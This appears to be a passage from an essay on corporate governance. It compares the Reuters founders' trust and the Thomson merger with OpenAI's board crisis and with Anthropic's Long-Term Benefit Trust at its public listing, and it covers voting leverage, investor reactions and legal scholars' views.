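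In May 2007 the Canadian company Thomson agreed to buy Reuters for about £8.7 billion. The Thomson family's holding company, Woodbridge, would own roughly 53% of the combined business, far above the limit. The trustees waived the limit for the family, and the merger took effect in April 2008. In return, Woodbridge promised to support the principles the trustees protected. The merged company, Thomson Reuters, also issued a new Founders Share, so the trustees kept their power to stop anyone else from taking control.

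A sceptic could say, with some justification, that the limit lasted only until someone rich enough wanted to break it. The limit existed to stop one owner from dominating Reuters, yet the trustees let one family have a majority. Future trustees can always decide that the mission requires an exception, and legal drafting cannot entirely prevent that.

The Reuters trustees had a great deal of leverage, even if one disagrees with their decision. Thomson could not complete the purchase without their approval, and no stockholders voted to overrule them. They approved it because they decided that Reuters would be stronger as part of a larger company, and they used their veto to get promises from its new owner.

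A financial stake would have made the Reuters trustees more likely to agree to the merger with Thomson. If their company had owned a tenth of Reuters, Thomson would have been offering it about £870 million for those shares, well above their market price before news of the talks. The trustees' company already had all the votes it needed to block the merger. More money could have helped only if the trustees had wanted to refuse and had enough to pay for whatever Reuters hoped to gain from the merger.

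The Reuters trustees also had an easier job than OpenAI's directors, because they could block the deal just by withholding consent, however angry Reuters' journalists or stockholders were. OpenAI's directors had to keep a company running after their decision, which required the cooperation of hundreds of people who disagreed with it.

Some decisions by the trust's directors would depend more on Anthropic's staff than others. If four of the directors voted against a merger that needed the board's approval, the merger would not go ahead. A vote to replace the chief executive would depend heavily on whether the staff accepted it. A vote to delay a model is somewhere in between, since angry engineers could work slowly or resign, but they could hardly sell the model to Anthropic's customers without the company.

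### The reply that votes remove directors

Defenders of the trust can reply that removing a director depends on votes, not wealth, and legally they are right. Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of Anthropic and cannot remove a single director. If Anthropic gave the trust a quarter of the company in non-voting stock, the trust would be extremely rich but would still elect four of the seven directors.

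Giving the trust voting stock would add only limited leverage. The co-founders' company could outvote the trust on the three board seats the trust doesn't fill, even if the trust bought every Class A share. The trust already has the right to fill a majority of the seats, which it could use to make the board more cautious.

The reply leaves out leverage that doesn't come from votes, such as Microsoft's in the OpenAI crisis. Microsoft had no vote and removed nobody, but it had the money and the business to offer OpenAI's employees jobs. That offer made their threat to leave believable, and the directors gave in. The directors had the votes to dismiss Altman, but they still had to persuade people to accept the result, and owning more of OpenAI would not have done that for them.

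### How investors and scholars saw the listing

Before Anthropic filed publicly, the investment research firm PitchBook (2026) scored the company's governance at 8.0 and expected the score to fall between 5.5 and 8.5 once the details were known. No other item on its scorecard had such a wide range, and most of the range was below 8.0. PitchBook listed the trust's future status among the unknowns, along with whether the Amodeis would have founder control. It treated the trust as a factor in the stock's value, which is reasonable for investors but leaves out most of the trust's purpose.

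Other investors thought the trust had too much leverage. Kahn reported in October that these critics expected special shares for the founders, together with the trust, to leave public shareholders little say over Anthropic's strategy.

Many people bought the stock anyway. Lichtenberg notes that large investors have fought unequal voting rights for years, but the companies they most want to own tend to have them. By Jay Ritter's figures, technology companies that have gone public since 1980 with more than one class of stock beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This helps explain why investors accept unequal votes, but it doesn't prove that they are good for a company, since founders can probably demand them most easily when their business is already exceptional.

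Investors' tolerance may not last. According to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), observers expected Anthropic to ask investors for patience during its first years on the market while it burned through billions of dollars. If the trust's directors delayed a major model, Anthropic would be asking for more patience from investors who had no vote on those directors. Those investors could still sell their shares, which would lower the price and make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money by issuing new ones.

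Legal scholars have mostly asked whether Anthropic will keep its promises when they become expensive. Frazier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, discussed this with Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School a few days before the listing. Tallarita has long been sceptical of companies that promise to serve everybody. In 2020 he and Lucian Bebchuk argued that directors have little incentive to help other people at stockholders' expense, and so should not be expected to. The trust is meant to address this objection by changing who chooses the directors.

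Corporate promises have a poor record when no one has the votes to enforce them. Ortutay recalls that Google put its motto, "Don't Be Evil", in its 2004 prospectus. The motto was not legally binding, and critics have since accused the company of abandoning it. Anthropic's trustees have more than a promise to rely on, because they can replace directors.

Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that choosing five people to oversee such large decisions is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". That seems right, but relying on a foundation with a stake is a similar gamble. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits" when so many of the OpenAI Foundation's directors are also on the company's board.

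Frazier also identified a problem that more money would not solve. He had seen nothing in Anthropic's prospectus that explicitly left it to the board to decide whether to release a powerful but dangerous model. Delaware law gives the board authority over the company's business, so the trust's four directors could claim that decision if they agreed. But they might have to establish their authority during a dispute with the chief executive.
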